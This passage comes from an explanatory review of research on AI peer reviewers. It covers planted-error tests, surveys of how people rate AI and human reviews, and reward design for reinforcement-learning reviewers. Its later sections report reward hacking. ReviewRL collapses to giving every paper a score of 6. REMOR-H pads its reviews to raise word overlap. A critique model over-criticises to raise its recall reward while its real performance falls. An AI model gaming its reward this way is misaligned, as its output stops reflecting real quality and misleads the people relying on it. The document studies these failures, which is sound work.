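Clanuwat's team therefore also tested the systems on papers that had been withdrawn, using the reasons their authors gave. The three-pass system named the exact error in 16% of cases and raised a similar problem in 26%. The other systems raised a similar problem in 5% to 18%. The planted errors may have been easier to find. Human raters read 50 of them and found that 34% did not flow from the neighbouring sentences, which could have drawn a model's attention. But the withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and theoretical physics, for which these systems were not designed, and some of the authors' reasons were vague. One said only that Lemma 9 had a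 flaw. The system's review had doubted the proof of Lemma 9, but o3 did not count this as an exact match.

### Two hundred articles from leading journals

Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, tested four current models on 200 articles published in 2026. The articles came from 20 journals in general science, the life sciences and clinical medicine, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews (75.6%). One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them. Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw, suited to the field, in each article. The models' detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%.

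Hamroun concludes that the models combine low specificity with low sensitivity. Specificity is the share of sound papers that a test passes, and sensitivity is the share of flawed papers that it catches. But the 75.6% is based on the models' verdicts, while the detection rates are based on whether a review named the planted flaw. Judged by its verdicts, the model that wanted major changes to every article would have perfect sensitivity, because it would object to every flawed one too. A fairer comparison would measure how much a model's verdict changes when the flaw is added.

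The disagreement among the models is more damaging. Whatever share of the articles needed major revision, at least one of the two extreme models is wrong by 41 percentage points or more.

Missing most of the planted flaws is a poor result, but human reviewers also miss many. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes an experiment in which investigators put nine significant errors into reports of clinical trials. Reviewers found three on average, and nearly a quarter found one or none. Hamroun's test used different errors and papers, so these figures are only a rough guide to how people would have scored on it. Human reviewers' scores on the same altered papers would be a better baseline, but none of the newer planted-error tests described here reports them.

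### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Planted errors vary a good deal in how much they matter. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes some that most reviewers would ignore, such as "effect" changed to "affect", or a quantity written with a capital letter in one equation and a lowercase letter elsewhere. A reviewer who doesn't mention these may have missed them or may have chosen to write about more important problems, so a single detection rate across all severities is hard to interpret.

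In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so each system missed some errors that others found. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information the paper needed.

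That pattern matters because omissions, such as an unreported failed experiment or change of plan, are common in real papers. A reviewer can find a contradiction by comparing two statements in the paper, but has to know what ought to be there to notice an omission. Yet the scientists in the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that models often criticise papers for leaving things out, sometimes wrongly. Apparently the models can predict what papers generally leave out, but are less good at checking whether the paper under review has done so.

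Litvak did not measure false alarms, and pooling every system's output would presumably pool the false alarms too. He also says nobody knows how closely his mix of errors resembles the mix in real papers, so 71 out of 100 is useful for comparing systems but is not an estimate of how many real errors a system would catch.

A model can write a plausible review of something it has not seen. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that AI reviewers described figures that the researchers had not given them, missed verified errors and gave inflated scores. Supplying the figures raised the scores slightly and made error detection worse.

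### Does publication show that a paper is sound?

Some researchers test whether a model's reviews predict publication. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, had GPT-4o referee papers from two finance meetings in 2024 and tracked the papers for two years. A paper that the model scored one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to appear in one of the three leading finance journals, after controlling for author reputation. All of the predictive power came from the model's judgements of correctness and exposition, and none from its judgements of originality and significance. The same pattern appeared in accounting papers and with GPT-5.

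Lu and colleagues conclude that models can check whether research is right but not whether it matters. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that AI reviewers raised more significant points than people did and were wrong more often. These findings seem to conflict, but the studies measured different things. Kim, Yoon and colleagues assessed whether the model's criticisms were correct and significant, while Lu and colleagues tested whether its marks for a finance paper predicted the paper's fate. The finance study shows that editors tended to publish the papers that the model thought correct, but editors can be wrong, so it cannot show that the model's judgements of correctness were right.

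A review that matches expert opinion is sometimes also correct. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes SPOT, a collection of 91 errors in 83 published papers, all confirmed by the papers' own authors. No model tested on it in 2025 found more than 21.1% of the errors. The best precision was 6.1%, but this may understate the models' accuracy, because a real error that wasn't on the list would have counted as a false positive.

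The same goes for Hamroun's 200 articles. Publication in *Nature* or *Cell* is decent evidence that an article has no glaring fault, but it doesn't rule out a serious one, so some of the models' objections to the unaltered versions may have been right. Planting an error doesn't help a tester count false alarms, because the paper has an unknown number of other errors. Someone competent still has to decide whether each unexpected criticism is true.

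## Do people prefer the better review?

Checking every criticism against the paper takes experts hundreds of hours. Asking people which reviews they like is much quicker. They can rate a review on a scale, for thoroughness for instance, or choose between two reviews of the same paper. The raters may be the paper's authors, the editors or area chairs who must decide on it, or annotators the researchers recruit.

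How to interpret a rater's preference for one review depends on what the rater knows. Authors know their paper thoroughly but have a stake in the verdict. An editor who reads only the two reviews has no stake, but usually can't tell whether the criticisms are true. In a blinded test, raters aren't told which review a model wrote, so their opinion of AI can't affect their preference unless they recognise the model's style.

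### From choices to a ranking

Suppose raters compare reviews from two AI systems, A and B, with human reviews of the same papers. They prefer A's review in 24 of 30 pairs, and B's in 20 of 30. The Bradley–Terry model, which ranks papers by giving each a strength $\theta$, can rank reviewers in the same way. If we set the human reviewers' strength to 0, the best-fitting value of $e^{\theta}$ for each system is its wins divided by its losses. That makes $\theta_A = \ln(24/6) \approx 1.39$ and $\theta_B = \ln(20/10) \approx 0.69$. The model also predicts how often raters would prefer A to B, although nobody compared them:

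$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}} = \frac{4}{4 + 2} \approx 0.67$$

The prediction assumes that raters judge all reviews on a single scale. It could fail if they prefer A to the human reviews for its detail, but prefer B to A for its brevity. The strength also reflects anything that makes raters choose a review, including its length and tone. The same caution applies to the win rates that developers report for models they have trained to review.

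### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest test of readers' opinions took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The organisers added one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). Their system, which used the now long-superseded GPT-5, examined each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

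Every AI review carried a label and appeared beside at least two human reviews. It gave no score and no recommendation.

The organisers then invited authors, reviewers and more senior committee members to rate their agreement with statements about individual reviews, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Biswas and colleagues don't report a response rate, but it must have been low among authors, who sent only 575 responses about AI reviews, enough to cover at most one AI review in 40. Responding was voluntary, and people with strong views on AI reviewing were probably the most likely to do it.

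AI reviews did better than human ones on six of the nine criteria. Their largest leads were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points that the respondent had not considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). They did worse on the other three, as respondents thought them more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), to contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and to make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). AI reviews can both find and make more errors, because a review that makes more technical claims has more chances to do either.

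These averages combine responses from authors and committee members in different proportions. Committee members supplied 71% of the responses about AI reviews but only 35% of those about human reviews. If authors gave every AI or human review a 0 and committee members gave every one a 0.5, the AI reviews would still average 0.18 points higher. Biswas and colleagues also analysed the groups separately and found consistently larger differences among authors, so the different proportions are unlikely to explain the AI reviews' large leads. But the smaller differences could easily be wrong by a substantial fraction of their size.

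In a separate test that didn't rely on opinions of the reviews, the team planted 783 faults in 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. That supports the respondents' impression that the system was good at finding errors, although no human reviewer took the test. Two people who inspected 35 of the faults agreed that only 22 were worth raising in a review.

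### Too many small points

The most common complaint in the written comments on the pilot was weak judgement of a paper's novelty and significance. Nitpicking and excessive length were also among the top five. The planted faults suggest that judgement of significance is weak partly because the system leaves out some of the problems it has found. The stage that looked for problems of significance found 53% of the planted faults of that kind, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

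Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, found a similar pattern in newer models. Across 2,000 papers from four conferences, the latest GPT and Claude models drew about half or more of their criticisms from the appendix, compared with 8.4% for people. A fault in an appendix can be fatal, for instance if it contains the proof, but Jiang found that the models' criticisms from deep in the appendix concerned fine technical details that were not central to the paper's contribution.

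This seems to conflict with the item-by-item study of *Nature*-family papers, in which scientists rated the models' criticisms as more significant than people's. But that study's five-item limit probably kept out most trivial criticisms, whereas many AAAI participants complained that the AI reviews were too long.

### King and Worthington's comparison

King and Worthington wanted to compare AI reviews with human reviews written under the best conditions they could find, so they used rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review faculty members' drafts before they are submitted to a journal. The reviewers read the whole paper, write at least one and a half to two pages, and aim to help the author rather than judge whether a journal should publish it. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review high or very high.

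The sample included every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 papers and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8, since superseded, reviewed each paper twice. In the matched condition it received the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. In the tuned condition it received a purpose-built prompt and could search the web. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared each AI review with the human one. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

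Three former journal editors also compared ten pairs each without knowing which reviews came from a model. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) and the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！* (2026) report the main results:

| Measure | Judge | AI reviews | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference (tuned AI reviews) | GPT-5.5 | 132 wins | 0 wins |
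| Average rating from 0 to 10 | GPT-5.5 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| Editors' preference | Three former editors | 26 of 30 choices | 4 of 30 choices |
| Claims that the manuscript contradicts (matched AI reviews) | A model with the manuscript | 57 of 1,039 (5.5%) | 152 of 956 (15.9%) |
| Invented references (tuned AI reviews) | Database search | 0 of 651 | No figure |

Only the last two rows test the substance of the reviews. The first three record opinions about them, as do GPT-5.5's separate comparisons in seven areas such as methods, weaknesses and sources, where the AI reviews won at least 92% of the time.

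GPT-5.5's unanimity is hard to interpret. The Bradley–Terry model gives an infinite gap in strength for 132 wins and no losses, so the result shows which side GPT-5.5 favoured but not by how much. Models may also favour the same kinds of reviews. For this reason, the bioinformatician Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects to using one model to judge another, citing Baumann and colleagues' finding that AI reviewers make similar judgements.

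King and Worthington tested the simplest versions of this objection. Claude rewrote the human reviews in its own style but kept their arguments, and they still won no comparisons. The AI reviews also won all 44 comparisons in which the two reviews were of similar length, according to 新智元. Style and length therefore don't explain GPT-5.5's choices, but a shared view of what a review ought to cover still might. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) reports critics' complaint that a language model had drawn up the areas for comparison. Human reviews averaged only 2.95 out of 10 for comments on figures and tables, partly because many didn't mention them. An expert who left out the figures because nothing was wrong with them, and wrote about something more important, would have lost marks.

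The editors' choices are better evidence of what people prefer, but there are few of them. According to 新智元, the editors agreed with one another 80% of the time and with GPT-5.5 87% of the time. The 87% repeats the finding that the editors chose the AI review 26 times out of 30, since GPT-5.5 practically always chose it. The 80% is more informative. If all three editors judged the same ten pairs, 80% agreement and 26 choices for the AI review together imply that the majority preferred the AI review for nine papers and the human review for one. With ten papers, the true rate at which a majority of editors prefers the AI review could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

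The editors hadn't read the manuscripts. Heng Li argues that they therefore couldn't judge the reviews' scientific depth, and critics cited by Erz doubt that the editors specialised in the manuscripts' subjects. The editors could see whether a criticism was clear and specific, but a specific criticism can still be false. The manuscripts' authors could better judge whether a criticism was true, but they had rated only the human reviews.

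Checking the reviews' claims against the manuscripts is the most convincing part of the study. A model split each review into statements and looked for evidence in the paper that contradicted them, without knowing who had written the review. A typical error was to complain that a paper had no robustness checks when one of its sections reported them. People rechecked 90 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly counted a statement by Claude as an error, so bias towards AI in the checker is unlikely to explain the lower error rate for AI reviews.

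The test is narrow, though. Statements that the checker couldn't verify counted towards the total but not as errors, so a reviewer could lower its error rate by being vague. A demand that makes no sense in the paper's field would also pass, as long as it described the paper accurately. This may partly explain why the scientists in the *Nature*-family study found the opposite, with more false or unclear criticisms from GPT-5.2 than from the best human reviewer. That reviewer was also the best of a panel, and Claude Opus 4.8 is a newer model than GPT-5.2. The check also covered the reviews that Claude wrote without tools, whereas the 132 wins came from the reviews it wrote with web access.

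King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, a conflict of interest that he and Worthington disclosed. But rapidPeer sells human reviews, so the result is bad for the service, and Jones (2026) reports in *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”* that King had set out to prove the value of human reviews.

### Two journals, two answers

King and Worthington cite two other comparisons of AI and human reviews, both from 2026 and based on manuscripts at medical journals. Rajakumar and colleagues compared reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal. The editors, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

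Both results could be right, because one concerns what the reviews contained and the other concerns how editors rated them. An editor may prefer a short, well-organised review to a rambling one that raises twice as many points. The choice of system also matters. AAAI's participants found its staged reviews more thorough than human reviews, roughly the reverse of the *BMJ Open* result.

### What raters reward

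The organisers of NeurIPS 2022 ran a randomised trial to see whether people mistake length for quality. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, took ten real reviews and made a longer version of each, raising the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions as sentences. They then randomly assigned 458 reviewers and area chairs, none of whom had handled the paper, to rate either the short or the long version. The raters also had the paper.

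The long versions scored 4.29 out of 7 on average, and the short ones 3.73. Padding had its largest effect on the coverage rating, raising it by 0.83 on a five-point scale, although the long reviews covered nothing more. Area chairs at ICML 2026 also rated longer reviews more highly. Those reviews may have been better, but better quality can't explain the higher scores in this trial.

The Bradley–Terry scale can roughly test whether this bias explains the editors' choices in King and Worthington's study. A randomly chosen rating of the long version of a review beat one of the short version 64% of the time, counting ties as half, so padding added about $\ln(0.64/0.36) \approx 0.58$. The editors' 26 choices out of 30 correspond to a gap of $\ln(26/4) \approx 1.87$. Subtracting 0.58 leaves 1.29, which means editors would still prefer the AI review 78% of the time, so a length bias of this size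 would not have been enough to produce their preference. This estimate is crude because the NeurIPS raters each saw only one version, while the editors saw two reviews side by side.

A stronger bias is that authors prefer reviews that favour their paper. Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of ratings. In each pair, the same author had rated two reviews of their paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were similar in length, and non-authors had rated them within a point of each other. Authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on the seven-point scale. Some of this gap may be justified, because an author can spot a misreading that outsiders miss. But the gap is large, and ratings from reviewers and area chairs showed no strong trend of this kind.

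This matters for the AAAI survey because human reviewers there gave scores, and many of their reviews must have been unfavourable, whereas the AI reviews never recommended rejection. An author angry about a low score had a reason to mark down the human review but not the AI one. That would help explain why authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. It probably isn't the whole explanation, since authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough. King and Worthington's comparison avoids the problem because neither kind of review had to recommend a decision and no author acted as a judge.

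A conference could reduce the bias by changing when authors rate the reviews they receive. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) proposes releasing reviews in sequence, so that authors can give feedback without retaliating for a bad score.

Even people with no stake often disagree about which review is better. Goldberg and colleagues compared how two raters scored the same pair of reviews, leaving out cases where either rater scored the two equally. The raters ranked the reviews in opposite orders 28% to 32% of the time, compared with 50% for random ratings. Reviewers disagree about papers at about the same rate.

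### Authors and editors as users

One can reply that reviews exist to help authors and editors, so a review they like is a good one. This argument has considerable merit. Authors can check a criticism against their own data, and they know whether a suggestion is practical. When AAAI's participants praised the AI reviews in writing, the most common reason was that the reviews suggested specific revisions to address their criticisms, a strength that counting matches with human reviewers would not have revealed.

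But authors are much better at judging the criticisms a review makes than at noticing those it lacks. If they overlooked an error in their paper, they won't know that the review overlooked it too. They may even prefer that review to one that found the error. This harms the paper's readers, who don't take part in the survey.

Editors have a different need because they must decide what to publish. Among AAAI's reviewers and senior committee members, only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 49.4% thought it had overlooked points that a human reviewer would likely have caught. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts King and Worthington's result for the part of reviewing that improves a paper, but argues that an accountable person should decide whether the paper is important enough for a journal. King and Worthington's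 data aren't relevant to that decision. They also didn't measure whether authors who followed the AI reviews ended up with better papers, which would test usefulness more directly than ratings do.

Usefulness also depends on what authors have to do with a review. Heng Li notes that AAAI didn't require authors to answer every point in its AI reviews, so they could ignore the trivial ones. Journals usually do require this, and Heng Li has seen an AI review with more than 30 points. Authors who had to reply to all of them might well rate it lower. Heng Li found no study of how AI reviews affect an ordinary journal's review cycle. The evidence from authors is also mixed. Heng Li cites Lemberger and colleagues, who found that authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

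## What happens when a model is trained to agree with reviewers?

Most of the measures described so far can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Training can reward a model for scoring papers close to the human average, or for writing a review that a judge model prefers to another. *ReviewRL* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used both rewards and reports what went wrong as well as what worked.

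### ReviewRL step by step

Zeng and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on ICLR 2024 papers paired with reviews, scores and written-out reasoning. The model also received passages from work related to each paper. Another model found these passages by writing three questions about the paper and searching a preprint library for answers.

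Reinforcement learning followed, on about 17,900 papers, mostly from ICLR and NeurIPS. The model wrote eight reviews of each paper, each with a score, and received a reward for each review. One part of the reward measures how close the model's score $A$ is to the average human score $\bar{H}$:

$$R_{\text{score}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(A - \bar{H})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

An exact match earns 1, and the reward falls along a bell curve as the two scores move apart. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. A format term, $R_{\text{format}}$, subtracts a point for each required part of the output that is missing, such as the model's reasoning. Zeng and colleagues add the two terms with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and cut off the sum so that it stays between 0 and 1:

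$$R_{\text{rule}} = \text{clip}\left(\alpha R_{\text{score}} + \beta R_{\text{format}},\; 0,\; 1\right)$$

The rest of the reward comes from a judge model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It compares the new review with a reference review of the same paper on factual accuracy, completeness, detail, comparison with related work, constructiveness and clarity. $R_{\text{judge}}$ is 1 if the judge prefers the new review and 0 if it prefers the reference. The final reward gives the two parts equal weight:

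$$R = \gamma R_{\text{rule}} + (1-\gamma) R_{\text{judge}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

### Why the scores collapsed to 6

When Zeng and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning and used only reinforcement learning, training collapsed and the model gave most papers a score of about 6, whatever their quality.

The earlier example of ten papers, with human scores of 4, 4, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8, shows how a sensible-looking reward can lead there. Reviewer A gives every paper a 6, while Reviewer B puts the papers in the right order but scores each one a point too low. With an illustrative width of $\sigma = 1$, their average rewards are

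$$R_A = \frac{6 \times 1 + 4 \times e^{-2}}{10} \approx 0.65, \qquad R_B = e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$$

Reviewer A earns more than B despite being unable to tell the papers apart. This result depends on the width of the curve. A wider curve penalises B's one-point misses less, and B earns more than A once $\sigma$ passes about 1.16. A reviewer who matched every score exactly would earn 1 at any width, so a model that always answers 6 is stuck on an easy strategy that is not the best one under this reward.

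Untrained models probably get stuck because their scores start too far from the human ones. They usually rate papers too highly, and on Zeng and colleagues' test papers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was typically about 3.5 points from the human average. At a width of 1, a miss of that size earns a reward of 0.002, so nearly all of the model's early reviews earn almost nothing and give it little to learn from. The quickest way to increase the reward is to move every score towards the range where most human averages lie, which in this data was 5 to 6. Once all eight reviews of a paper give it a 6, they earn the same reward for their scores, and the model can no longer learn anything about the paper from that part of the reward.

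Zeng and colleagues also rebalanced the data, using fewer papers with middling scores and more with extreme scores. Removing four of the six middling papers from the example shows why this helps: Reviewer A's average falls to 0.42, while Reviewer B's stays at 0.61. In practice, rebalancing reduced the collapse but did not prevent it. Combining it with fine-tuning produced a model that used the whole scale.

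Training on human scores then made the model better at ranking papers. On 472 ICLR 2025 papers, chosen to spread evenly over the rating scale, its Spearman correlation with the average human scores rose from 0.34 after fine-tuning to 0.63 after reinforcement learning. Its mean squared error fell only from 2.83 to 2.59. ReviewRL may still give many papers the same score. That is the likeliest explanation for why it put only 58% of pairs in the right order on a measure that counts ties as misses, but reached 0.81 on the concordance index, another measure of ranking.

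### What a reward for scores does to the text

If a model is rewarded only for its score, the text of its review does not affect the reward, so a review that identifies a broken proof gets the same reward as a vague one with the same score. Better analysis can raise the reward only indirectly, by making the score more accurate.

Zeng and colleagues report that this reward alone led to generic reviews that lacked depth and practical advice. They tested this by removing the judge model from the reward and keeping the score and format terms. A different judge, Llama-3.3-70B, then rated the reviews from 1 to 5.

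| Training | Analytical depth | Useful suggestions | Correctness of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 3.99 | 3.97 | 4.18 |
| Reinforcement learning without the judge | 3.96 | 3.90 | 4.17 |
| Reinforcement learning with the judge | 4.18 | 4.12 | 4.52 |

Without the judge, reinforcement learning left the text about as good as it had been. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding accurate scores does not deepen a model's criticism, but it does not show that it makes the criticism shallower. "Generic" is also relative here, since the version without the judge was still rated higher for depth than DeepReviewer (3.80) and CycleReviewer (3.00), two earlier systems trained by fine-tuning alone.

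The table's last column is a model's assessment of whether the claims are correct, and no expert checked the claims. ReviewRL's ratings on all seven qualities in the test rose together. Zeng and colleagues conclude that good reviewing requires many skills at once, but the same pattern would appear if the judge based all seven ratings on a single overall impression of each review.

### A judge model moves the problem

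Adding a judge rewards the model for improving its text, but only in ways that the judge detects and prefers. If the score term counts in full and no part of the output is missing, a model that gave all ten papers a 6 but won every comparison would earn $0.5 \times 0.65 + 0.5 \approx 0.83$. A model that got every score exactly right but won half of its comparisons would earn 0.75. Training would favour the first model. That is reasonable if the judge prefers true and important criticisms, but if it prefers confident, detailed prose, the model will learn to write that.

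The judge may give higher scores to text that resembles its own. It and ReviewRL both come from the Qwen family, and for many papers the reference review was another model's summary of the human reviews. Such a bias would reward ReviewRL for writing like a model, even where a human reviewer did better.

Zeng and colleagues measured the gains with a judge from another model family, so quirks specific to the Qwen judge cannot explain ReviewRL's ratings. Preferences that the two judges share may still explain them. Models from different developers agree with one another about papers more than they agree with people, and the same could easily be true of reviews.

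Correcting one known fault in a reward can also create another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a general-purpose model. Reinforcement learning often makes answers too long, so Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the penalty produced neither the shorter answers nor the problems on open questions.

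They also prove that no score on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish removing a bias from introducing a new one, because the trained model produces responses unlike those in the set. The remedy is to measure several qualities of the trained model's own responses. Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published attempts to remove a bias from a reward reported enough evidence to show that it had worked.

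Better instructions can make a judge less likely to reward vague advice. *ActReview* (2026) points out that a generic rubric may reward a review for recommending more experiments, whether the paper lacks a robustness test or a comparison with another method. It therefore writes a separate rubric for each weakness in each paper, using several attempts by a fine-tuned model to identify common errors in such reviews. If a rubric rewards recommending the wrong experiment, the model learns to recommend it.

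### REMOR and the weight of human preference

Another option is to reward each feature of a good review separately. *REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) uses software that labels each sentence of a review as one or more of eight types, including criticism, praise, examples, suggestions, and comments on methods or results. The reward for each type is based on how much of the review it makes up. A ninth part of the reward uses METEOR, a measure of word overlap first used for translation, to compare the review with the manuscript as a sign of relevance.

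Taechoyotin and Acuna trained one model, REMOR-U, with equal weight on each part. For another, REMOR-H, they used a version of the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the weights from 130 comparisons in which people had chosen between two reviews.

The estimated weights add up to 9, and word overlap received 8.67 of that. Suggestions received 0.16, comments on a paper's importance 0.11, and every other part, including criticism, 0.01. Taechoyotin and Acuna had set 0.01 as the minimum weight so that no part would drop out.

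They conclude that people do not favour criticism, perhaps because it feels negative, but 130 votes are limited evidence for that. A different fit to the same votes gave criticism a weight of 1.42 and word overlap a weight of 3.73, although it predicted the votes less well ($F_1$ of 0.44 against 0.55). People may also have preferred reviews that engaged closely with the paper, and such reviews naturally repeat more of its words.

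Training then broke that link. REMOR-H learned to raise word overlap, but its developers, Taechoyotin and Acuna, found its reviews too long, redundant and hard to follow as a whole, though the individual comments resembled REMOR-U's. They blame the overlap measure, which can approach its maximum only if the review is long enough to contain most of the manuscript. They judged the reviews from REMOR-H, the model trained on human preferences, to be worse than REMOR-U's, but they did not run a blinded comparison.

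Equal weights have problems too. They reward praise as much as criticism, and REMOR-U scored 0.47 for praise and 0.27 for criticism. A sentence that does several things at once can also count towards several rewards. Neither version of the reward tests substance. The software can recognise that a sentence criticises the methods, but a false criticism gets the same reward as a true one. Both models received more than twice the average reward of human reviews, which shows that they learned what the reward measures, but not that they review better than people.

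### ProReviewer's rewards for investigation

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tried to reward both the review and the work behind it. Their 8-billion-parameter model reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of the paper's claims and its own open questions and notes. It can mark a claim as supported, weak or invalid, and revise that judgement after reading further. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log.

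The reward has four parts. One is a penalty for invalid steps, which include citing a log entry that does not exist and finishing before reading all the main sections. Another checks that the review has a summary, a strength, a weakness and a score. A judge model rates technical depth and grounding, meaning how far the criticisms refer to specific content in the paper. The last part rewards closeness to the average human score:

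$$R_{\text{score}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|A - \bar{H}|}{9}\right)$$

This formula avoids one of ReviewRL's problems, because even a model that is five points out gets a higher reward for moving one point closer. The constant answer still scores slightly higher in the ten-paper example, where Reviewer A gets 0.91 and Reviewer B gets 0.89. ProReviewer reached 0.88 on 1,000 ICLR 2026 papers, which corresponds to an average error of about 1.1 points. A model that gave every paper the average score might do about as well, so this result is weak evidence that ProReviewer can tell good papers from bad ones.

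The penalties make the model open each section and keep a log, but they don't test whether it understood what it read, so a false log entry satisfies the reward as well as a true one. Fang and colleagues had two people check the model's understanding separately. Of 120 points from ProReviewer's reviews, 98% followed from the log entries they cited, but 13% of the cited entries misrepresented the paper. Many of those mistakes came from reading the wrong row or column of a table.

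Fang and colleagues also tested whether the trained model could find logical errors, which its reward does not include. They made three versions of each of 115 papers, planting a different error in each version, such as a conclusion that no longer follows from its result. ProReviewer identified 27% of the errors. The team's own version of ReviewRL, built on the same base model, identified 17%, and two systems that had only been fine-tuned identified 2% and 5%. The judge that counted the detections was correct on 88% of those it accepted, so the true rates are probably a little different.

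A detection rate of 27% is low, but this is the best evidence that a trained reviewer can improve in substance. It is weaker evidence that any particular reward caused the improvement. Fang and colleagues say their version of ReviewRL used the same reward functions as ProReviewer, so the gap between those two comes from ProReviewer's log and the way it reads. The gap between both and the fine-tuned systems could come from reinforcement learning or from other differences in design. ProReviewer sometimes recorded the planted error in its log but left it out of the review. No part of the reward specifically encouraged it to report the most serious problem it had found.

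Much of the improvement from reinforcement learning was in basic reliability, with the share of valid, correctly formatted reviews rising from 29% to 99%. Among successful reviews, the average quality score from judge models rose by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five experienced reviewers, who did not know which system wrote each review, also preferred ProReviewer to every competitor for depth, grounding and practical advice.

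### InternReviewer's citation checks

Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, distrust judge models because different judges and prompts can give different rewards for the same review. They therefore based the reward for their reviewing model, InternReviewer, mostly on rules that a program can check. The model gets the highest format score if its review has all the required headings and is between 2,000 and 10,000 characters long. It must search for related papers, but not too often. Its citations must match its reference list, and it is penalised if even one paper on that list did not come from the search tool.

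Only one part of the reward concerns the content of the criticism. A model called POLAR-7B compares the generated review with a human review and gives the pair a similarity score $s$. Su and colleagues convert this score into a reward of $2\tanh(s/10)$, which levels off at −2 and 2. They left out human ratings because published ratings often reflect the discussion after the initial review.

Applying that formula to the published average similarity scores gives a breakdown of what InternReviewer gained from training:

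| Part of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Headings and length | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Number of searches | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Citations match the reference list | −0.93 | 0.79 |
| References come from the search tool | −0.82 | 0.86 |
| Similarity to a human review | −0.46 | −0.18 |
| Total | 0.05 | 3.97 |

The two citation checks account for about 87% of the improvement and similarity to a human review for about 7%. The rewards for format and searching reached their maximum within the first 100 of roughly 800 training steps, and the base model was already close to the maximum for format. Su and colleagues keep these rewards because the model might otherwise stop searching and following the format. But a reward that every review earns in full cannot teach the model to write better reviews, so most of the remaining progress had to come from the citation checks and similarity.

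The reference check compares each cited title with the search log, which reliably catches invented references, a serious fault. But it does not test whether the cited paper supports the review's point, and it penalises genuine references that the model remembers but did not look up. Rewarding similarity to a human review is another way of rewarding agreement, so it would favour a false criticism that a human reviewer had also made.

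People preferred InternReviewer's review to a human one in 85% of comparisons, compared with 80% for the base model and 90% for GPT-5.2. Most of what made people prefer InternReviewer's reviews to human ones was therefore present before the reward training. All of the published win rates are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 comparisons for each system. If that is right, the training added one win. GPT-5.2 also did badly on the citation checks, so the annotators either did not look up the references or cared more about other things.

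### Direct evidence of reward hacking

The clearest demonstration comes from models that critique chatbot answers rather than papers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training such models to match critiques written by people. At first, the reward was recall, the share of the human critique's points that the model also made. As the model learned to make too many criticisms, its reward rose and its benchmark results got worse.

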